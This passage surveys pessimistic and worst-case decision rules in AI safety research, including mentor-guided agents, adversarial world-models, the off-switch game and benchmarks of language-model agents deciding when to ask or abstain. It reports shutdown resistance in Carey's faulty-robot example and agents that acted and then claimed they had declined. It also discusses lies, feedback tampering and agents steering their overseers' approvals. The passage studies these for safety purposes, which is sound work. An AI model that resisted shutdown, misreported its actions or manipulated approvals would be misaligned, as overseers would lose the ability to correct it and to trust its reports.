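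All of these guarantees require realizability, which means that the true world is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption mild by listing every world a computer could simulate, but then nobody can run the agent. Even with a short list, their algorithm examines every possible future up to some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. If each step has only two actions and two rewards, there are about $10^{276}$ futures to examine.

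The performance results also give no timescale, so the agent could do worse than its mentor for a million years and still satisfy them. Cohen and Hutter note that no general limit on an agent's losses is possible in worlds with traps, where one wrong action can destroy all future reward. Limits on how often an agent must ask its mentor require stronger assumptions.

The results also don't show that the agent will become much better than its mentor. Cohen worries that it might never become "particularly superhuman" at a level of pessimism high enough to be safe. There is a known stronger guarantee, that an agent eventually becomes optimal in any world on its list, but it is incompatible with safety because such an agent has to keep trying dangerous things.

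Cohen and Hutter do give an informal reason for hope. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern in its experience if it is more than 99% sure the pattern is real, and people often miss such patterns. But in the worked example, guaranteeing safety required 99.99999999% pessimism, and people probably miss far fewer patterns that are that certain. The theorem gives a sufficient level of pessimism, so a lower level might be safe in practice, but nobody has shown how much lower it could be.

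Shah has doubts about both this agent and impact measures because of the same trade-off. Shah also sees their appeal, because avoiding existential catastrophe may only require that AI systems don't do "crazy high-impact things" in new situations.

The pessimistic agent avoids new events, even small ones, whereas an impact measure penalizes large changes whether or not they are new. The pessimistic agent could therefore repeat a destructive act if the mentor had done it before and the reward had stayed high. Its advantage is that it can hand a decision to the mentor, who knows much of what people care about and can judge the case. An agent with a neutral impact measure can only do less when the penalty discourages an action.

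### A small working version

In 2021, Jamie Bernardi, David Reber and colleagues built a simplified version with Cohen as their research mentor, as *How Teams Went About Their Research at AI Safety Camp* describes. Their agent keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a list of worlds, and judges the action by a low point in that range, much like a lower confidence bound.

The *Pessimistic Agents* team tested the agent in a gridworld surrounded by cliffs, where stepping over the edge meant a reward of 0 forever. The mentor moved at random but never stepped off. The agent eventually stopped asking for help, earned more reward than the mentor and never fell. A random mentor is easy to beat, so the test gives little evidence about whether an agent can improve on a skilled person. The team's code repository lists the gridworld version as finished, the version for continuous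 environments as in progress and the faithful Bayesian version as on hold.

### Training against an adversary

Cohen's 2020 post suggests a way to avoid listing world-models. An adversary could take the agent's plan and search for a simple world that fits past observations but makes the plan turn out badly. Cohen's later post *Safety Cases for Pessimism* develops this into a training method with three repeating parts:

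1. The agent acts in the real world and collects data.
2. The adversary, a second network, learns a world-model. Its prediction error must stay close to that of the best model available, but within that limit it makes the agent's reward as low as possible.
3. The agent practices in the adversary's world and learns a policy that does well there.

The adversary's leeway plays the role of $\beta$. If the error counts both how badly a model fits and how many bits it takes to describe, then a world with a relative probability of $2^{-20}$ has an error 20 bits above the best. The adversary needs at least 20 bits of leeway to choose that world.

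Cohen uses the method to sketch a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power have long written safety cases, but the same paper finds significant limitations in the alignment community's attempts to borrow from those fields.

Cohen's argument about lying begins with training data in which every lie earned the lowest reward. These data fit both a world where only detected lies are punished and a world where all lies are. A liar gets less reward in the second world, so the adversary should choose it. The agent can then try subtle new lies during practice, and each one earns a low reward. It should learn not to lie, even if the most likely explanation of the data is that only detected lies are punished. The same argument applies to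 tampering with feedback.

An ordinary agent meets many situations for the first time after training. The main advantage of this method is that the agent can practice new actions during training, in a world where they go badly. But the argument assumes that the adversary will find the right world, and training may not reach that world even if it exists. The argument also assumes reliable data. Every lie that fooled the graders and earned a high reward makes the harsher world fit the data worse, so designers would have to train on questions to which they know the answers.

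### Asking what a model knows

A system that predicts what a camera will show may detect that someone has tampered with the camera even when the video looks normal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask how to train such a system to report what it knows. In their standard example, a camera films a diamond in a vault. People label videos by whether the diamond is there, and a model with access to the predictor's internal state, called the reporter, is trained to give the same answers.

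These labels would fit both a direct translator, which reports the information the predictor has about the diamond, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ when a thief leaves a convincing fake image, but no labels in the training data distinguish the two.

Cohen suggests training many reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is gone. Reporters that wrongly call the diamond safe do no harm as long as one direct translator is among them, whereas researchers usually judge a training method by whether it could produce a bad reporter. Cohen also suggests training a single reporter with a small penalty whenever it reports that the diamond is there.

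Adding reporters doesn't help if they all learn to simulate a human, just as an ensemble of reward models can't correct an error its members share. But a wide variety of reporters can produce false alarms. If all the training videos came from dry days, one reporter might answer "gone" whenever it rains, and people would soon ignore its alarms.

### Adversarial models in practice

Offline reinforcement learning already has working versions of the adversary. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, first fit a model $m$ to a log of past experience, then alternate between two updates. One trains the agent's policy $\pi$ partly on simulated experience from the model. The other changes the model to reduce

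$$\lambda V_m(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log m(s',r\mid s,a)\big]$$

The first term lowers the value of the agent's policy, and the second keeps the model's predictions of the next state $s'$ and reward $r$ close to the logged data $D$. The second term dominates where $D$ has plenty of data. Elsewhere, the model can become as pessimistic as the training allows.

On 12 simulated running, hopping and walking tasks, RAMBO scored a total of 826.2, compared with 694.4 without the adversarial updates and 767.4 for conservative Q-learning. On the six D4RL mazes, it scored 67.0, less than a quarter of conservative Q-learning's total. Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each task by testing the agents in the simulator. On some tasks, the best setting had $\lambda=0$, which turns off the adversarial updates.

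The adversary is also hard to control. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) noticed that RAMBO's usual $\lambda$ is only 0.0003. On one half-cheetah log, raising it to 0.005 did not clearly change the agent's value estimates. At 0.05 the estimates became extremely negative, and at 0.1 training collapsed. A safety case that depends on setting the adversary's leeway would need a much more predictable control.

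Qiao and colleagues' own method considers all the states within a distance $\xi$ of each next state in the log and trains the model to predict one about as bad as the worst of them. A larger $\xi$ means more pessimism. The method did significantly better than RAMBO. A distance limit makes sense for small errors in predicting where a robot's legs will be. It is less clear how the method would lead a model to predict a world where undetected lies are punished, since that world differs from the most likely one in its rules.

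*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reintroduces something like a mentor in the form of a reference policy. An adversary chooses a model that fits the data and makes the agent perform as badly as possible relative to that policy. If the agent copies the reference policy, the difference in performance is exactly 0 in every model, so the agent always has an acceptable fallback, however pessimistic the adversary's model is.

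### Pessimism about chosen questions

Without such a fallback, an adversary with too much leeway can stop the agent from acting at all by finding a plausible way for every action to lead to disaster. Cohen's example of a needless fear is that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. More experience can help, since a model has to fit the cases in which people took a ferry on a Tuesday and nothing bad followed. Designers can also reduce the adversary's leeway until it can't choose such a complicated world, but this may also rule out complicated worlds that contain real dangers.

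Cohen also suggests being pessimistic only about certain questions. An agent trained on examples of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is lying, but use ordinary averages for everything else. A statement with a 5% chance of being a lie might then be unacceptable, while a 5% chance of a late ferry would be a minor drawback.

This would make a useful agent much more likely, but it loses some of the original design's advantage. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids disasters that nobody has thought of, whereas a designer who chooses the questions has to know which dangers matter and have examples of them. Cohen adds that an agent hampered by too much pessimism at least fails gracefully. That is true of the agent, but its developers may respond by making it less pessimistic until it does what they want.

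## Asking for help without a prior over worlds

The pessimistic agent decides when to ask its mentor for help by weighing every world on its list, and nobody can run that calculation on a list long enough to be sure of containing the real world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a simpler test that requires no list of worlds and no prior. The agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has asked about before.

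### Risks that multiply

At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$, which describes its situation in $n$ numbers. It either picks an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through every step is the product of the payoffs, so the agent's regret compared with the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ is

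$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

If the mentor would avoid catastrophe 99% of the time and the agent 95% of the time, the regret is 0.04.

The agent never sees these payoffs. A driver who runs a red light and gets home safely doesn't learn how likely a crash was. The agent can therefore learn about danger only from the mentor's answers.

In most learning theory, the average loss per step only has to shrink toward zero. That is too weak here because even tiny risks add up over a long task, so Plaut and colleagues require the total added risk to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows.

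They also assume that advice transfers between similar inputs, which they call local generalization:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

If the agent is in situation $x$ and copies what the mentor did in situation $x'$, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's choice in $x$ by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. SafeOpt's slope limit is a similar assumption, but SafeOpt can measure safety directly.

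### Why a few questions aren't enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that local generalization alone isn't enough for an agent to avoid catastrophe if it rarely asks for help. If the share of steps on which it asks shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, there are problems on which its regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

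The proof divides the range of inputs into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The danger is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking local generalization. A separate coin flip determines which action is safe in each section, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others, and the agent has to guess in any section it hasn't asked about.

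The number of sections matters. Take a million steps, 100 questions and $L=1$:

| Sections | Sections where the agent must guess | Average risk of a wrong action | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly none | 1 in 400 | Up to 100% |
| 10,000 | At least 9,900 | 1 in 40,000 | 0.0004% |
| 1,000,000 | At least 999,900 | 1 in 4 million | 88% |

With 100 sections, the agent can ask once in each. With a million, it guesses in almost all of them, but wrong guesses do little harm. The proof uses a number in between, large enough that the agent can't ask about most sections and small enough that wrong guesses together do substantial harm.

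The mentor in this proof is like a doctor who makes a different arbitrary decision for every narrow band of blood pressure, so watching the doctor never reveals a pattern. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible mentor, but real mentors are usually more predictable than this one.

### An agent that asks when it is far from familiar ground

For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "treat anyone whose blood pressure is above a cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because any cutoff that treats the patient with the lower of two pressures also treats the patient with the higher one. A finite VC dimension is enough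 if nobody can choose the inputs too precisely. If an adversary can, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even cutoff rules don't meet.

With two possible actions, the agent does the following at each step:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor, then lowers the weight of every policy in the class that would have acted differently.
2. If it didn't ask, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and notes the action that policy proposes.
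3. It searches its list of earlier unfamiliar inputs for one that is close to the current input and where the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none, it asks and adds the answer to the list.
4. If there is one, it takes the proposed action.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm from each mistake. With a million steps and one input dimension, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent asks at random on 10% of steps and treats inputs within 0.0001 of each other as close. It makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of about 0.0001, so its regret is about 0.01. It asks about 100,000 random questions and about 10,000 more because an input is unfamiliar.

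In general, the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For a million steps, that gives:

| Input dimensions | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks for help on most steps, and the bound still allows it to add a 52% risk of catastrophe. Lowering that bound to 1% would take $10^{42}$ steps, and the agent would ask on a tenth of them. The table omits logarithmic factors that make the regret bound at least 14 times larger, so even the one-dimensional guarantee is weak at a million steps. These are upper bounds, and an agent may do much better on an ordinary problem.

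The agent never calculates a worst case, but its distance check limits how bad the worst case can be. For any payoff that satisfies local generalization, an approved action can be worse than the mentor's by at most $L$ times the distance to the matching input. The uncertainty set contains all these payoffs, and the guarantee holds for each of them without the agent knowing $L$. If advice didn't transfer between inputs at all, any mistake could be fatal, and learning the mentor's policy almost perfectly wouldn't be enough.

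### When actions can't be undone

The 2024 model compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so an agent that drives into a dead end is judged against a mentor who is in the dead end too. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, and requires the agent to earn reward as well as stay safe. Its environments can have infinitely many states, some of them impossible to leave, and the agent gets only one attempt.

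They prove that an agent with small enough total regret in the earlier sense also does well here. The bad event at each step is now that the agent ends up somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone, and the most it can lose by this is all the reward in the remaining steps. The loss in reward over $T$ steps is therefore at most about $T$ times the earlier regret. For a million steps in one dimension, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent loses about 3% of the available reward and asks 32,000 questions. In ten dimensions, it loses 53% and asks 530,000.

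The agent must observe its situation completely, know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and judge perfectly how far its situation is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this last requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with a dataset of past decisions could greatly reduce how many questions the agent asks.

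### What a list of worlds buys

An agent that starts with a list of hypotheses can ask far fewer questions. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the list is finite, and each hypothesis describes both the world and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take a best action with at least some small probability.

The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the advisor would never take that action. If so, the action might be a trap, and the agent lets the advisor act instead.

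For example, imagine two levers, one safe and one that ends all future reward. The agent doesn't know which is which, so each lever is forbidden under one hypothesis, and the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor pulls the left lever. That rules out the hypothesis that the left lever is the trap, so the agent can pull it from then on.

Kosoy's agent is thus pessimistic about traps but not about reward. It can also do better than its advisor, because it needs to see the best actions only occasionally, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will nearly match its mentor. With a planning horizon of about a million steps, Kosoy's formulas give a regret of about 0.03 and only about 32 delegations, ignoring constants. Both figures grow with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, so ten hypotheses multiply them by about 32, which makes the regret bound useless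 at that horizon. The theorem also requires the list of hypotheses to include the true one, and it requires finitely many states and actions. Cohen and Hutter's agent can handle an infinite list, but its guarantees don't include rates.

### Deferring for the sake of expected value

An agent can also have a reason to defer without being pessimistic at all. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −40:

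| | Good plan (90%) | Bad plan (10%) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −40 | 5 | −40 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes expected value waits for the human to decide, because it can learn from the decision whether its plan is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot using maximin also refuses to act, but has no reason to prefer waiting to switching itself off.

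The incentive to wait weakens if the human makes mistakes. In the example, waiting beats acting only if the human decides wrongly less than 31% of the time. If the robot thought the plan had only a 1% chance of being bad, that limit would fall to about 4%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't simply add uncertainty, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is less useful.

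Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this kind of deference fails when the robot's beliefs are wrong, which is when people most need the off switch. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty robot always takes the risky action, even if the human orders it to shut down. The human therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games, which lowers their average score over all games by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the other games can't make up for this, and the human's average score is negative whatever they do.

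Pessimism wouldn't fix this, because the faulty robot values the risky action at 2 even in its worst case. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order helps, raising the human's average result to 0.9. But if the robot can find a route on which the button doesn't work, the faulty version takes it. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward made even the correct version switch itself off. When the reward matched what the robot expected to gain by continuing, a trivial additional gain was enough to make it avoid the button.

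*Human Control* (2023) proves that a value-learning agent will obey shutdown orders under certain conditions. One is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, a condition that a worried operator may struggle to meet.

### Whether language models know when to ask

The agents in these theorems follow a rule for when to ask, but language-model agents mostly have to use their judgment. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tests this judgment on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. A model should hand over a decision when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a person's time. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $5, it should ask whenever the chance of error is above 5%. A model that puts its error rate at 2% when the true rate is 20% will never ask, and will lose $20 per decision on average instead of $5. Depending on the task, some models overestimated their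 accuracy and acted when they should have deferred, while others underestimated it and handed over decisions they could have made themselves.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information from each of 300 database and coding tasks. The agents usually had to start work before they could notice the gaps. They could ask a simulated human, who supplied the missing information only if a question targeted one of them. These are the shares of tasks solved in at least one of three tries, along with how well the agents asked:

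| | All information given | Had to ask | Gaps found | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

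The drops are so steep partly because an agent fails a task if it misses a single gap. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each gap would find all the gaps in an average task only about 15% of the time. Still, the GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for each relevant question, a smaller penalty for each irrelevant one, and a further reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks. This result is more encouraging than the attempt to teach small office agents to ask about ambiguous contacts, in which none learned to do so.

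*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should do one task and should refuse or ask about the other, for example because two records conflict. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right. Across 17 models, the average success rate was 80.6% when the agent should act and 59.1% when it should stop. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. All the models in both benchmarks are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

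The models were no more careful when their actions would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email, compared with 61.8% of requests for information only. When the warning sign appeared during a task, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

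Training models to reason doesn't seem to solve this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that include unanswerable ones and found that such training made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models can often detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to report it. Simple instructions may help more. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), telling 12 models to quit when unsure made them substantially safer across 144 high-stakes scenarios, with little loss of helpfulness.

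### When the mentor fails

Even an agent that asks at the right times depends on good answers. In the theorems, asking carries no penalty and the mentor never tires. At one step per second, a million steps take under 12 days, and 100,000 questions would mean one every ten seconds. A person answering at that rate would soon approve things without reading them. If their error rate passed 31%, the robot in the off-switch example would do better to act alone, so asking too often can make the answers too unreliable to be useful. Trinh and colleagues discourage excessive asking by scoring agents on the relevance of their questions as well as on the gaps they find. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions scores only about 15%.

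Mentors also make mistakes, and an agent with zero regret is still as likely to cause a catastrophe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that job. A single mistake can spread because their algorithm keeps the wrong answer on its list and can use it to justify the same action in every similar situation. Kosoy's agent treats any action the advisor might take as safe, so an advisor who sometimes steps into traps can lead the agent into them.

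Manipulation is harder to model. In Plaut and colleagues' work, the mentor sees the same input as the agent and answers by a fixed policy, so the agent can't influence the answer. But a language-model agent writes its own question and chooses which facts to include. If its developers reward finished tasks and count a refusal as a failure, they also reward requests that get approved, whether or not the plan is safe. Such an agent could ask before every risky step, as its rules require, and still do what an informed person would have forbidden.

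An agent's messages can also mislead people about whether it deferred at all. In 115 of Liu and colleagues' test runs, about 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped, it took the action and then told the user that it had declined. Checking the agent's messages against the record of its actions exposed 98 of these cases.

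## General theories of worst-case decision-making

The designs described so far take their worst cases over different things, from tables of transitions to models of a mentor, and each rule was built for a specific problem. Economists have asked more generally what preferences an agent must have to count as choosing by the worst case. The answer helps to show which of these rules are related and what else an agent accepts by adopting one.

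### The axioms of maxmin expected utility

The best-known theory is Gilboa and Schmeidler's, in which an agent values each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. An act is anything whose result depends on facts the agent doesn't know, such as a bet on an urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent chooses this way exactly when its preferences satisfy five axioms:

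1. Ordering: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences never run in a circle.
2. Certainty independence: mixing two acts with the same sure thing, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
3. Continuity: no act is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
4. Monotonicity: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the facts are, the agent likes it at least as much.
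5. Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

Ordinary expected utility uses a stronger version of the second axiom, in which the agent's preference between two acts must stay the same when both are mixed with any third act, not just a sure thing. Ellsberg's urns show why Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened it. Suppose a person is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from urn B, whose proportions are unknown. If each bet is mixed half and half with the red bet, the first becomes a coin toss that decides which color to bet on, while the second is still a bet on red. Under the stronger axiom, the person must be indifferent between them. But the coin toss gives a 50% chance of winning whatever urn B contains, just like a bet on urn A. The person would therefore have to be indifferent between the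 urns, and most people aren't.

The coin toss is a hedge, because the black bet does well exactly when the red bet does badly. With the earlier range of 40 to 60 black balls, each bet alone is worth $40 and the hedge is worth $50. A sure thing can't hedge anything, so the weaker axiom allows this preference.

Some rules in this field violate the axioms. The variance penalty for reward models breaks monotonicity. If two models score one answer 1 and 10 and both score another answer 1, a penalty equal to the variance puts the first answer at −14.75 and the second at 1. The adversary penalized for KL divergence breaks certainty independence. With the ten reward models from the earlier example and $\beta=1$, a sure score of 0.3 beats the uncertain answer, which is worth 0.18. Mixing each half and half with a sure 0 reverses the ranking, with the uncertain answer now worth 0.20 and the sure score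 0.15.

A broader theory covers the KL adversary too. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, describe a theorem by Cerreia and colleagues in which any uncertainty-averse agent that meets some standard conditions values an act at

$$V(f)=\inf_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]+c\big(\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)],P\big)\big\}$$

One general rule scores an act by the minimum, over all distributions $P$, of its expected utility under $P$ plus a term $c(P)$. If $c$ is zero inside a set of distributions and infinite outside it, this rule is Gilboa and Schmeidler's. If $c$ is $\beta$ times a KL divergence, the minimization is the reward-model adversary's. Minimax regret, which the agent that asked about carpets used, belongs to a different family because the regret of an act depends on which other acts were available.

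The axioms don't determine which set a designer should use. The theorem recovers a unique set from the agent's preferences, but any closed, convex set satisfies the axioms, even one that contains only a single, badly wrong distribution. Nehring points out that inference from behavior alone can't reveal anything beyond behavior. For example, a person who values urn B at $40 may know that it holds 40 to 60 black balls, or may know nothing about it and be only mildly cautious. The axioms therefore make pessimism coherent, but for it to be safe, the set has to come from another source, such as a confidence interval or a list of sufficiently credible models.

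### Remote disasters and ordinary choices

According to the economist John Harsanyi, maximin was the prevailing view of rational choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until people noticed its implications. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) gives the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight there. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so a person following maximin would stay in New York however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi adds that such a person could never cross a street either.

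Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, notes that Harsanyi's traveler takes the minimum over outcomes, while Gilboa and Schmeidler take it over expected utilities. This distinction answers part of Harsanyi's objection. Suppose the New York job has a utility of 40, the Chicago job 100 and death −1,000,000. If the traveler's set contains crash probabilities of up to one in a million, the lowest expected utility of flying to Chicago is about 99, so the traveler takes the flight under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

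But Harsanyi's basic objection, that behavior shouldn't depend wholly on an unlikely contingency regardless of how unlikely it is, applies to hypotheses as much as to crashes. The same traveler stays home if the set contains any crash probability above about one in 17,000, no matter how little the traveler believes it. In the worked example of the agent with a mentor, the agent had to take seriously worlds with a credibility of about one in 10 billion. One such world in which planes always crash would be enough to keep the agent from flying. A higher cutoff would exclude that world, but the decision would then change abruptly when a hypothesis crossed the cutoff.

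Rostek proposes a milder rule, which ranks acts by a chosen quantile of their outcomes, such as the median. An agent that uses the fifth percentile will fly, because it ignores any risk below 5%, however severe the outcome. This makes the rule a poor one when the concern is a rare catastrophe.

Harsanyi claims that maximin produces sensible decisions only where it roughly matches expected utility maximization. This is persuasive for air travel, where crash statistics are very reliable, but less so for an agent whose probabilities are in doubt. Much of the disagreement is about whether a good prior is available.

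### Plans that reverse as evidence arrives

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to what happens when a pessimist learns something. The problem shows up in an urn that Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, use. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green. Suppose the agent thinks that between 15 and 45 are blue, and a winning bet pays $90. The trouble takes three steps:

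1. Before the draw, the agent compares a bet on "red or green" with one on "blue or green". The second wins with 60 balls for certain, so it is worth $60. The first might win with only 45, so it is worth $45. The agent plans to bet on blue or green.
2. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent that it isn't green. The agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule.
3. The chance of red is now at least 40% and the chance of blue at least a third. The red bet is worth $36 and the blue bet $30, so the agent wants to switch.

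If the ball had been green, both bets would have won. So whatever the agent hears, it ends up liking "red or green" at least as much as the other bet, even though it preferred the other bet beforehand.

This can lose the agent money for certain. Suppose it can bet on "red or green" for free, or pay $1 to bet on "blue or green" with the right to switch to the free bet later. If it doesn't foresee its change of mind, it pays the $1, then switches if it hears that the ball isn't green. Whatever the ball's color, it ends up with the payoff of the free bet minus $1.

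An agent that does foresee the switch would pay up to $15 not to hear the news, because without the news it can keep a bet worth $60 rather than end up with one worth $45. That would be worrying in an agent that is supposed to learn about danger from a human.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these oddities are trade-offs that arise naturally when the odds are unknown. This reply has some merit. The bet on blue or green has known odds only as long as both colors are possible, so news about green destroys the hedge, and refusing the news is a way to protect it.

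Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's subjects are misapplying a good habit. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet often knows more about the odds, so it makes sense to assume the worst, but nobody has rigged the urn in a laboratory. An optimizing agent has more reason for pessimism. Its search picks out options it has overrated, so its choices tend to turn out worse than it expected, as if someone had rigged the odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument is therefore weaker against lower confidence bounds than against a dislike of urn B.

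### Restricting the set

Epstein and Schneider remove the reversals by restricting agents to rectangular sets of distributions. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with another member's probabilities for what follows that news. They prove that a maxmin agent's plans stay consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule.

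The agent can then work backwards, taking the worst case one step at a time:

$$V_t=\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}_t}\mathbb{E}_m\big[u_t+\gamma V_{t+1}\big]$$

where $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the set of probabilities it considers for the next step. Pessimistic value iteration has the same structure, since it subtracts a separate penalty at each step.

Consistency requires a larger set of distributions. In the urn example, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one includes distributions that put the chance of red anywhere from 20% to 56%, although the agent knows exactly a third of the balls are red. "Blue or green" is now worth only $40, while "red or green" is still worth $45, so the agent prefers "red or green" from the start. This makes it consistent, but it is the opposite of the preference the theory was meant to explain. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this and conclude that consistency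 may be the wrong requirement in some settings. They think it is natural in many others, such as a random walk where the agent is uncertain about each next step.

The same loss occurs whenever separate steps share an unknown cause. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is fixed somewhere between 40% and 60%. Two tosses then match at least half the time. A step-by-step worst-case analysis assumes the chance of heads is 40% after a head and 60% after a tail, so it puts the chance of a match at 40%.

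A rectangular set must also fit the order in which the agent receives information. The original urn set would cause no reversals if the agent learned whether the ball was red instead of whether it was green. A designer must therefore know in advance what the agent will learn and when. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, prove that under a standard monotonicity condition, any agent that values plans recursively must remain equally cautious about unknown odds when every payoff rises by the same amount, so being better off can't make it more willing to bet on them.

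### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Larger sets of distributions don't help an agent that can't write down the true one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this case. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, written as Diffractor and Vanessa, they point out that the real world contains the agent and may contain more complex agents. The agent can't compute any hypothesis that describes such a world exactly, so realizability fails and the usual Bayesian guarantees no longer hold.

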